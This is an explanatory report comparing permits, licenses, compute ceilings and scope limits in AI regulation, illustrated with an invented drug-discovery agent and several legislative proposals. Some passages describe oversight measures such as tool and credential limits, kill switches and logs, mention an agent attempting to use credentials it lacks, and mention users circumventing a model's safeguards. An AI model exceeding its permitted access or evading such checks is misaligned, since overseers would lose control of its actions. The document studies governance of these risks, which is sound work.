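# Permits, licenses, ceilings and scope limits in AI regulation

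## What a permit, a license, a ceiling and a scope limit are

AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments apply to building, selling and using artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Some proposals concern future artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The proposals differ in what they regulate and how. A government might require developers to get permission before they train a model, cap the computation that anyone may use, or leave developers free to act but make them pay for any damage.

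The vocabulary of AI regulation is loose. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press calls all of them "AI legislation". The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, groups three terms in the phrase "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and authorizes no mandatory version of any of them for new AI models.

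The terms also overlap in older US law. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, counts a permit as a kind of license, alongside certificates, registrations and even some exemptions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, therefore defines a permit by its function. Under its definition, a permit is an agency's discretionary permission, open to review in court, to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit, whatever the agency calls it. "Licensing" is used just as broadly. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites proposals that apply the word to developing a model, deploying one and operating a large data center. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says a licensing regime needs eligibility criteria, which concern the applicant, or standards for evaluation before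 sale, which concern the product.

Permits, licenses and model approvals, in the narrow senses used here, are all forms of prior permission, which means the law forbids an activity until an authority allows it. A permit allows one specified activity or system, usually with conditions and an end date. A license allows a person or company to carry on a kind of activity after showing they are fit to do so, as a medical license does. Model approval is permission to train or release one particular model after a regulator has reviewed the evidence of its safety.

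A scope limit restricts the tasks, fields, users, places, tools or degree of autonomy allowed in any use of a system. A permit-based scope limit is one attached to a permit. The system may operate within the scope the permit names, and anything outside it needs new permission. A ceiling is an upper limit on capability or computation that no applicant may exceed, however good its safeguards.

A license determines who may act, a scope permit determines the purpose they may act for, and a ceiling limits how far anyone may go. Other policy tools require no permission. Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of its size or spending, use-based regulation imposes them based on what an AI system is used for, and liability makes someone pay for harm after it occurs.

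### Four questions about any rule

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies the AI rules of five jurisdictions partly by whether they address a technology or its applications and whether they intervene before or after the fact. Four similar questions are enough to distinguish permits, licenses, ceilings and scope limits: what the rule applies to, whether the activity is allowed or forbidden by default, whether the rule acts before or after the activity, and what it limits.

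Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation applies to the molecule even more than to the firm. AI rules have more possible targets, including chips, training runs and companies. For chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that could require a cryptographic license for a very large training run. The license would expire, so the authority could withdraw permission by declining to renew it. For training runs, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path on which companies first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps need preapproval of the kind regulators require for rocket launches. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large developers as companies.

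One product may need several permissions, each covering something different. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and separately certifies the manufacture of duplicates.

On the second question, the activity is forbidden by default under all the permission levers, whereas it is allowed by default under company duties and liability. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) calls licensing and prohibition two sides of the same coin, which is true of some permits but hardly true of others. ACUS places permits on a continuum between exemption and prohibition. For a specific permit, the agency investigates one applicant's plans and writes conditions to fit them. The strictest specific permits take so much time and money that they come close to a ban. For a general permit,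 the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category can go ahead, sometimes without even giving notice.

Timing is mostly the easiest of the four questions. LawAI classes licensing, testing before deployment and capability restrictions as preventive measures, and incident reporting as a responsive one. Tort liability, the ordinary law under which injured people sue for compensation, has elements of both, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. A law can require a developer to test a model and hand over the results without giving anyone power to stop the release. Carpenter and Ezell call a scheme model approval when it combines required testing with a regulator's veto. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that the regulator may exercise this veto before marketing or, in some schemes, before development.

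The answers to the last question, what a rule limits, vary most for scope limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a paper on software agents that act for a user, separates task scoping (which actions the agent may perform) from resource scoping (which data, tools and interfaces it may use). Each constrains the other. For example, an agent without access to a payment system cannot make payments, even if its task list allows them. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, lists more limits, including prohibited actions, accounts, counterparties, the duration of the mandate and the conditions for revoking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes limiting autonomy itself. An outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy for an agent with given tools in a given environment. None of these is a government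 permit, but a government permit could set any of the same limits.

### Triggers and training compute

A trigger is the measurable fact that brings a developer, model or use under a rule. People confuse triggers with ceilings because both are often numbers. The usual trigger for frontier models is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the European Union, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider may contest this, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Neither rule prohibited training above its threshold, whereas a ceiling at 10²⁶ would prohibit any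 larger training run.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that such thresholds determine what developers must do as capability rises but have little effect on who downstream may obtain that capability.

Two facts about a language model are enough for a rough estimate of its training compute. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values inside the network. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the developer runs through the network in training. The approximation is

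C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the active parameters and D the training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, from a research group that tracks AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes twice as many, so four. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the same formula and the same reason for the factor. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. For those, only the parameters in the sub-networks at work enter the count.

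Now suppose that an invented developer trains a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters (500 billion) on 10¹⁴ tokens (100 trillion):

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 30 times a threshold of 10²⁵ and 3 times a threshold of 10²⁶. The size is realistic. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gave around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

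In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30 percent. For the invented run, that allows an estimate anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, all of which is above both thresholds. A provider may also calculate the estimate from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's examples uses an H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it in use. With those values, the invented run would occupy 100,000 chips for about seventy days.

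The Commission's count also includes computation outside the main training run. Suppose the developer used an earlier model of the same size to generate 10¹³ tokens of private training text. The forward passes for that text take 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ operations, which equals the EU threshold even without the main run. The developer must count all of these operations, including those used to generate samples it rejected. It may leave out evaluations of the finished model.

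### The same model under each lever

The developer wants to sell its model as an agent for drug-discovery laboratories, where it would read papers, propose molecules and schedule experiments. Six months after the sale, a customer has the agent run its computer networks, including granting access rights, changing firewall settings and installing updates. No one has retrained the model. The table shows each lever without conditions borrowed from the others, except where an entry mentions them.

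| Lever | Who must act first | What the check covers | Is the later use a breach? | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit with a scope limit | The developer applies before the sale | The agent in drug discovery, with the tasks, tools and users that the permit names | Yes: running networks needs a new permit | The customer; also the developer, if the permit obliges it to keep customers within scope |
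| License | The developer applies before it enters the business | The company's fitness, such as its staff, security and past conduct | No, unless a license condition covers customers' uses | No one; under such a condition, the developer |
| Model approval | The developer submits evidence before training or release | The safety of this model | No, if the approval is for release in general | No one |
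| Ceiling | The developer keeps below the limit; there is nothing to apply for | The size of the training run, or the model's measured capability | No; under a ceiling of 10²⁶ the breach came earlier, in training | The developer, for the training run |
| Duties on the company | The developer, once it is large enough to fall under the rule | Whether it publishes, reports and keeps to its procedures as the law requires | No, though a serious incident may create a duty to report | No one; the developer, if it fails to report |
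| Regulation of uses | Whoever must meet the rules for the use in question | Compliance with the rules for laboratories and, later, for networks | Only if the customer breaks the rules for running networks | The customer |
| Liability | No one | Nothing in advance; after harm, a court examines cause and care | No; the use matters legally only if harm follows | No breach to assign; the customer, the developer or both may have to pay |

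Only a permit with a scope limit makes it unlawful in itself for the customer to switch the model from drug discovery to a network project. Use-based regulation comes closest, because the new use is subject to new rules, but a customer who follows those rules has done nothing wrong. Under the other kinds of regulation, the result depends on how the rules are worded. If a regulator approves the model "for use in drug discovery" and forbids other uses, that approval is in effect a permit with a scope limit, and the customer's network project breaches it.

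The move does not change whether a compute trigger is met. In the EU, a customer that modifies a model can become a provider, with a provider's obligations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the indicative test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 10²⁶ operations. The customer gave the agent new tools and new instructions, which used no training compute.

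A legislature can use several of these tools at once. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval regulation coexists with liability and other forms of governance in many fields, and that drug regulators also inspect factories, order further trials after approval and take products off the market. For the invented developer, a statute might set a ceiling at 10²⁷ operations, license companies that train above 10²⁶, require approval for each of their models, and permit this agent for three years in named laboratories. The training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is under the ceiling, but the developer still needs the license, the approval and the permit before it can sell the agent. When the customer gives the agent control of its networks, it breaks the terms of the permit, but the developer's license and the model's approval remain in force. If the agent then brings the networks down and another business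 loses its records, that business can sue as well, and the court may have to divide the damages between the customer and the developer, even though the developer complied with the permit.

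## The case for permits that limit what a system may do

If a laboratory has a scope permit to use an AI agent for drug discovery but puts the agent in charge of its computer networks, the laboratory breaks the law as soon as the agent changes a firewall setting, before any records are lost. Supporters of scope permits want the law to apply this early so that an authority can step in while the change is still easy to reverse. The drawback is that the developer has to list what the system may do, show that it can do those things safely, and apply again whenever the list grows.

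### From application to suspension

Suppose the invented developer applies before its first sale. Its application describes a deployment as well as a model, so it has to name the agent's tasks, its users, the tools it can reach and how far it may go before a person must approve. The entries might look like this:

| Part of the scope | What the developer asks for | Evidence it submits | A change that would need an amendment |
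|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Read papers, propose molecules, schedule experiments | Tests on those tasks, including attempts to get help with poisons | Writing protocols for trials on patients |
| Users | Trained staff of twenty named laboratories | How it checks identities and closes accounts | A new laboratory |
| Tools | A literature database, a simulator, the laboratory's calendar | Tests showing that the agent's credentials open nothing else | The purchasing system |
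| Autonomy | A chemist approves each experiment | Trials in which chemists had to catch planted errors | Routine experiments without approval |

The evidence is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the risk stays below a stated level. Here the safety case only has to cover an agent with three tools in twenty laboratories. Nobody has to show that the same agent would be safe running a payroll, so the authority decides a much narrower question than whether the model is safe in general.

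The authority can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. It might require the developer to log every use of a tool, carry insurance, report any attempt by the agent to use a credential it does not hold, and reapply after three years. The logs are the main evidence of compliance. An inspector who finds a call to a firewall in the logs has found a breach, and doesn't need to establish what the laboratory was trying to achieve.

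A laboratory that wants the agent to order reagents must ask the developer to apply for a permit amendment. The application can be short because only one tool is new, but the authority should still review that tool in combination with the existing ones, since an agent that can both design a molecule and buy the ingredients can do more than an agent with only one of those abilities.

After a breach, the authority suspends the permit for some or all of the laboratories, depending on who caused the breach. If one laboratory connected the agent to its networks on its own, that laboratory loses access and the other nineteen continue. If the developer shipped the connection, all twenty lose access. Suspension is quick when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can close accounts, but a developer that has handed out the weights (the trained parameters) cannot shut off the copies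 other people run.

### Widening the scope

A permit can start narrow and expand. California, for example, has separate permits for testing self-driving vehicles with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially, each with a minimum mileage, according to Inside Global Tech. An AI authority could require a minimum number of completed tasks instead.

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose chemists review *n* experiment plans from the agent and find no dangerous one. If each plan independently has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

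(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 clean plans, the authority can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one plan in 1,000 is dangerous. That may be enough to let routine experiments go ahead without a chemist's approval. If the twenty laboratories together run 100 experiments a week, collecting this evidence takes thirty weeks.

The same formula shows the limits of learning from experience. If a harm is so grave that the authority will accept only a one-in-ten-million chance of it, the laboratories would need 30 million clean plans, which would take well over five thousand years at the same pace. The record also covers only drug discovery with one version of the model. It supports allowing more users and more autonomy in that work, but it's poor evidence about running networks, and a major update to the model weakens it even for drug discovery.

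In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, therefore asks for more than a good record from autonomous systems. He wants guarantees that limit a system's scope of action, and by a guarantee he means a probability together with a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proof can supply the reason, but concedes that proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Anything like the drug-discovery agent is too complex to cover as a whole, though a developer might still prove something about the small program that decides which tools the agent can reach.

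### The Center for AI Policy's bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published model legislation called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main parts include a new federal agency, permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers (Center for AI Policy, *Release*, 2024). Most of the detail here comes from *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section reading of the text.

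The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and its developer has no duties under the bill. Initially, any system whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, counts as low-concern.

A system becomes medium-concern at 10²⁴ operations, unless it meets the criteria for a higher level. Before training, the developer registers a plan that lists the people responsible, the maximum compute, the location, the system's purpose and its expected final scores on benchmarks the agency selects. The developer then tests the system every month. If the system reaches 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must stop training and report the result.

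High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or are at or very near the frontier. They need four permits, which cover the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. The deployment permit is the closest to a scope permit. It covers one final version of a model for a specific set of users, and a developer that substantially changes either must reapply. The training permit also limits scope, because adding features that were not in the original application requires a new permit.

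The bill tells the agency to define the top level, extremely high-concern systems, within twelve months and to set the requirements for deploying them within thirty months. The agency is to consider whether developers have mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned (reliably does what people intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to replicate itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. In thezvi's view, hardly any system that belonged at this level could pass, so the top level is in effect a ban on systems the agency has yet to define.

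Three officials chosen at random would score each application within 60 days. They could reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, and a refused applicant could go to an appeal board and then to court. The criteria include the plan for monitoring the system and shutting it down, the risk that plug-ins or later modifications make it more dangerous, and the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Judging the applicant this way puts a licensing test inside a permit, and thezvi worries that it would let officials shut out newcomers or people they dislike, even when an applicant has followed every rule.

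The bill gives specialized systems a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. Its examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Systems with public weights would, by thezvi's count, fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, because the developer can't trace the users, control changes or shut the system down. The bill still requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic decisions for or against these systems.

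On the day of its release, the bill had no congressional sponsor, according to a Politico Pro passage quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and also narrow AI with limited applications, for which the earlier bill required a two-page form. For the rest, independent auditors would have to certify the safeguards, and a new federal office would review the audits and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center called the new bill a template for legislators and admitted that it was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing. Neither version became law, and the Center has since closed for lack of funding.

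### ControlAI's application licenses

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, another advocacy group, comes closer to a permit for named purposes. It proposes an independent US agency that would issue three kinds of license. Developers would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Data centers and cloud providers would need a compute license above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is about a hundred H100 chips at peak speed. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the purposes and sectors the model would be used for. The application license is a scope permit, as this report uses the term, because it covers one system in a declared scope.

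According to a footnote in ControlAI's plan, the application license is meant to stop a company from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved as a narrow tool. This could happen if AI were left to the regulators of each sector, as some members of Congress favor. A company could present the model to one regulator as, say, a tool for scheduling hospital staff, and get approval from officials who looked only at the scheduling. The plan guards against this in two ways. The company has to declare every purpose and sector, so approval for hospitals gives it no right to sell the model to banks. And if the model is above the compute threshold, it already needs a training license, for which the developer must show how it will manage the risks and shut the system down. The training license is the stronger safeguard for models above the threshold, because it applies even if the company lies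 about its purposes.

The exception for routine cases needs careful wording. In the US plan, approval is automatic for an application that is substantially similar to an existing license and brings no significant capability upgrade, though the developer still needs any approvals its sector requires. ControlAI's brief for the United Kingdom gives automatic approval to applications "with no significant capability upgrades." Read literally, that would automatically approve the drug-discovery agent's move to computer networks, because the model is the same as before. The test also has to require a similar purpose, because the scope limit was written for cases like this one.

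ControlAI also lists things that no license could allow, even for models below the thresholds. For example, a system may not access external systems or networks, even with authorization, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe.

### Aguirre's risk tiers

Aguirre first assigns a system to a tier by how many of three properties it is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers declared purposes later. He argues that the most acute risks come from combining the three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or complex actions with real-world effects, without much human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what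 it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
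| 3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus controllability, cybersecurity, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
| 4 | Above a cap on compute | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Where approval is needed for deployment, it has to come from the authorities of every country where people can use the model.

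Aguirre's count of strong properties puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it is strong only in intelligence. A self-driving car, strong only in autonomy, is also in tier 1, as is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is general but neither autonomous nor at expert level. The count is crude in places. Aguirre lists MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Read literally, the scheme therefore puts a game-playing program in tier 2, which requires registration and outside audits. He also suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier than its one strong property would give it. He is right, but a regulator who follows this suggestion is again considering what the system is for.

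The most important words in the definitions are "easily be made". A developer might promise to sell an expert-level general model only as a passive adviser. If any competent programmer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon, Aguirre's scheme still counts it as strong in autonomy and puts it in tier 3, whatever the permit says about supervision. The deployment permit in the Center's bill and ControlAI's application license both rely more on what the developer declares. Aguirre's test is harder to evade, but it also leaves much less room for general models. The frontier models that companies sold as agents in 2026 would probably be in tier 3 or close to it.

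### Why supporters expect narrow systems to go ahead

The best argument for scope permits is that a system's danger depends heavily on what people let it do. If a model suggests the wrong molecule to a chemist, the chemist may notice. But the wrong molecule gets delivered if the same model has a budget to order from a supplier and no one is watching. An authority can require the first arrangement and forbid the second without understanding how the network works inside, which developers don't understand either.

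If that is right, a government can permit narrow and supervised systems now and hold back general autonomous ones until somebody produces the evidence, rather than allowing or stopping all advanced AI. Aguirre thinks this would mean giving up surprisingly little. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, he points out that some of the most capable systems are narrow, and that AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Medicine would advance more slowly than with general autonomous AI, which he calls a real loss. But a society that waits can still build the general system later, and it may not be able to undo building one too early.

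The argument is most convincing for systems that are narrow by construction. AlphaFold, for example, can't run a network, with or without a permit. A general model with a narrow permit still has its other abilities, and the permit only restricts how they may be used. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on generality, capability or autonomy tends to increase the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

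A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee a narrow system either. Jules Robins, a reader of the 2024 bill whom thezvi quotes, gives the example of a model that predicts supply and demand. The best way to forecast prices is to forecast everything that affects them, from harvests to wars, so a developer with a modest commercial aim might train a system with a very broad understanding of the world. On a form of less than two pages, the system would look like economic forecasting, which the bill lists for the fast track.

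Limits on use also do little about dangers that arise before a sale or without one. A thief who steals the weights can ignore the permit, and a system could cause harm inside the company during training. Both groups and Aguirre seem to accept this, since none of them relies on limits on use alone. The Center's 2024 bill has separate permits for hardware, training and weights. ControlAI puts a training license underneath the application license, and Aguirre requires approval of a safety plan before anyone trains a tier 3 system. Under these proposals, regulators would use scope permits to decide which deployments can go ahead, and would decide separately whether the model may be built at all.

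A law that holds back general systems was also easier to write before companies were selling them. The Center's 2024 bill had a grandfather clause for existing systems, so models already on sale could have stayed on the market while their successors applied for permits. If a legislature passed the same clause now, it would exempt far more capable models than those available in 2024.

### Too many purposes to list

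People use a general model to write wedding speeches, check contracts, debug software and plan experiments. A permit that lists every allowed purpose would need thousands of entries and soon be out of date. A permit for "office assistance" would be short but would allow almost anything. On this view, a permit for named purposes makes sense for a medical device but not for a chatbot.

The Center's bill illustrates the difficulty. Developers of medium-concern systems have to state the AI's purpose, a requirement that thezvi finds "kind of weird." Developers of high-concern systems need a new training permit for each feature they add, but it is unclear what counts as a feature. When thezvi asked Google's Gemini to interpret the clause, it speculated that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, while an improvement in the model's speed would not, although speed matters more for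 safety.

Supporters can reply that a permit doesn't need a complete list of purposes. It can limit who has access, which tools the system can reach and how long it may act without approval. These limits are easier to write down and to check, since a laboratory is either on the list or not. An agent with no administrator's password can't reconfigure a firewall, even if its operator believes that doing so is part of drug discovery. The distinction between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting its resources comes from the work on delegation to software agents, and for a general model it is better to start with the resources. The permit can still include a short description of the purpose to help someone decide whether it should cover a new tool.

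This reply works well for the drug-discovery agent, whose tools are specific. It works less well when the tool is general. A web browser gives an agent access to shops, banks, mail and other people's servers, so a permit that lists "a browser" allows all the purposes it was supposed to exclude. The authority would have to list permitted sites or require a person to approve each purchase and login, and either restriction would remove much of the agent's value to buyers.

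Limits on tools also don't help when the model's answers are themselves dangerous. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only a text box, so the permit has to restrict who can use the model or which topics it will discuss with them. If a company wants to offer the whole public a general assistant with a browser, there is hardly any scope left to limit. The authority would have to decide whether the model is safe for nearly everything, which amounts to approving the model itself. Scope permits are therefore reasonable for specialized products and for restricted access to dangerous functions, but they offer little for the general assistants that most people use.

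### A limit that OpenAI set for itself

GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of restricted access. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the safeguards through a program called Daybreak, according to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

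This is a scope limit by user group, on one model, and it shows that a developer can sell a general system while reserving some functions for selected users. No permit is involved. OpenAI chose the testers and decided what everyone else's version would refuse, and it can revise both decisions.

Under a legal permit, OpenAI would have to apply for an amendment to make the expansion through Daybreak. It would have to show an authority how it checks the new users and what happened with the first ones, and the authority could refuse. OpenAI's own blueprint of June 2026 proposes a larger federal role. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write several state AI laws into federal law, preempt the states, and strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That center could house an authority that reviews such applications.

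A permit law would also cover people who have made no voluntary commitments. A competitor with an equally capable model would need permission for the same functions, whether or not it was as cautious as OpenAI. A tester who used Astra against a target outside the permitted scope would break the law as well as a contract with OpenAI, and the authority could act even if OpenAI wanted to keep the matter quiet.

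Permits would also bind the government, which might matter to companies that dislike them. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes the result as "de facto licensing" under a framework that is voluntary in name only. A developer in this position has no application to file and no published list of what would satisfy officials. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which its opponents called authoritarian, would at least have given Anthropic a 60-day deadline, an appeal board and a route to court. However, it would also have let the President suspend permits in a declared emergency.

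The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests because of safeguards that OpenAI built. A permit would not change those safeguards, so a user who found a way around them in September could still use the same method when the permit came into force.

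## The case for licensing developers and approving models

A rule about what people may use a model like Astra for comes too late if they can get around its safeguards. Someone outside the company would need to test those safeguards before release. If the worry is that a thief could steal the weights, someone would need to check the company's security before it trains the model. Licensing and model approval make such checks a legal requirement, but they also let officials delay products that may turn out to be harmless.

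### Three gates

Politicians and researchers use "licensing" for at least three kinds of decision. A company license covers the developer. Model approval includes both a training approval, which covers one planned training run, and a release approval, which allows the developer to release one finished model outside the company.

Officials decide whether to license a company by examining its people and procedures. They can visit the data center, read the incident records and ask who has the power to stop a training run before any model exists. But a well-run company can still train a model with a dangerous ability that nobody expected, and the company's license is no evidence that the model is safe. A new company also has hardly any track record to inspect.

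A developer seeking approval to train a model can show its design, data, planned computation, security and results from smaller models. The model itself doesn't exist yet, so the official has to judge a forecast of what it will be able to do. Researchers can forecast a model's general performance from its compute and data, but the official wants to know about specific abilities, such as whether the model will be able to help design a nerve agent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that researchers might discover similar scaling laws for dangerous capabilities.

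A release approval rests on much better evidence, because officials can test the finished model, but harm can occur before they do. Suppose the hypothetical developer of the drug-discovery agent finishes training in March and applies for release in September. For six months the weights sit on its servers while its engineers use the model to write code and paid testers try it out. If an intruder copies the weights in April, or an employee uses the model to attack someone, requiring approval for release will not have prevented it. Anderljung and colleagues also describe a developer that never plans to release its model and instead uses it to create intellectual property to sell.

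They therefore consider licensing development as well as deployment, and give two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even for a test flight. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and admit inspectors, even if they never sell anything.

### What people asked for in 2023

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before developers deploy their models. On May 16 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. In answers quoted in *Certified Safe*, he supported risk assessments before deployment and compared the licensing he had in mind to the rules for other high-risk industries. *Certified Safe* also lists Dario Amodei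 of Anthropic as a supporter of approval.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed that summer. Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper is more cautious than its reputation as the founding text of AI licensing suggests. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. They wanted governments to start with safety standards, better tests and expert staff, and to reserve licenses for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm where weaker rules looked inadequate.

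They also treated release as a matter of degree. For a model that could help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, they proposed release with restrictions, such as identity checks on users, limits on further training and a ban on some applications. They proposed not releasing an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture without help, and thought the developer should consider deleting the model.

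In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a US AI act. To keep a license, developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the licensing authority could audit any applicant. This would mostly be a license for the company, since officials would check that it has a testing program without deciding whether a particular model passed.

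Supporters of licensing in 2023 agreed less than their shared use of the word suggests. Altman stressed assessment of the model, the senators' conditions were mainly about the company, and Matheny worried about security and the global spread of powerful models. A law could have satisfied any one of them without satisfying the others.

### The gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024) is the most detailed plan for the technical side of the three gates. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new aircraft designs and assigns certification to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The invented developer's training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is large enough to require the full process.

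The developer first reports how much computation it plans to use. Normally, only training runs above 10²⁶ operations go on to further review, but the regulator can also include a slightly smaller run or one with an unusual design. This step screens out most projects before anyone assesses safety.

The developer next applies for training authorization. It describes the model, its data, the training timeline and where it plans to deploy the model, and proves that its data centers can resist the attackers such a model would attract. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several checkpoints during training, with a range of error for each. The regulator uses those predictions to decide how much security to require. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because predicting too high means paying for security it doesn't need, while predicting too low risks a pause in the middle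 of an expensive run.

Suppose the developer predicts that a third of the way through training, after 10²⁶ operations, the model will solve between 35 and 45 percent of a set of laboratory-planning problems, but it solves 70 percent. The developer must then revise its later predictions and, if the new ones are much higher, strengthen its security. A board of officials and independent experts can stop the run if it would probably not have authorized training based on the new figures. Few other proposals let anyone intervene at this stage, when the model is unfinished but already worth stealing.

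While the model trains, the two sides write the certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet before release. In aviation, these requirements are very specific. For example, a two-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for ten minutes after a landing. New features get their own special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

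Nobody can yet write a numerical requirement that limits how useful a model may be to a bomb-maker. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that are demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but it is hard to have all three. A benchmark score is demonstrable and specific but leaves out most of what could go wrong. The requirement that "the model must not help with weapons" covers a great deal, but no finite set of tests can prove that a model meets it. *Certified Safe* rates both writing a complete list of requirements and proving that each is met as "deep" challenges, meaning problems that need significant further work before approval can succeed.

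After training, the developer runs the agreed experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The regulator, which has full access to the weights, repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without announcing which. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model and redo many of the tests, or ask for permission to deploy it for a use with less demanding requirements. For instance, a model for trusted employees may need less testing for bias than one for the public.

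A successful developer receives a deployment card listing the conditions under which it may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer then repeats capability tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate. Unlike the scope permits described earlier, the certificate has no regular renewal date.

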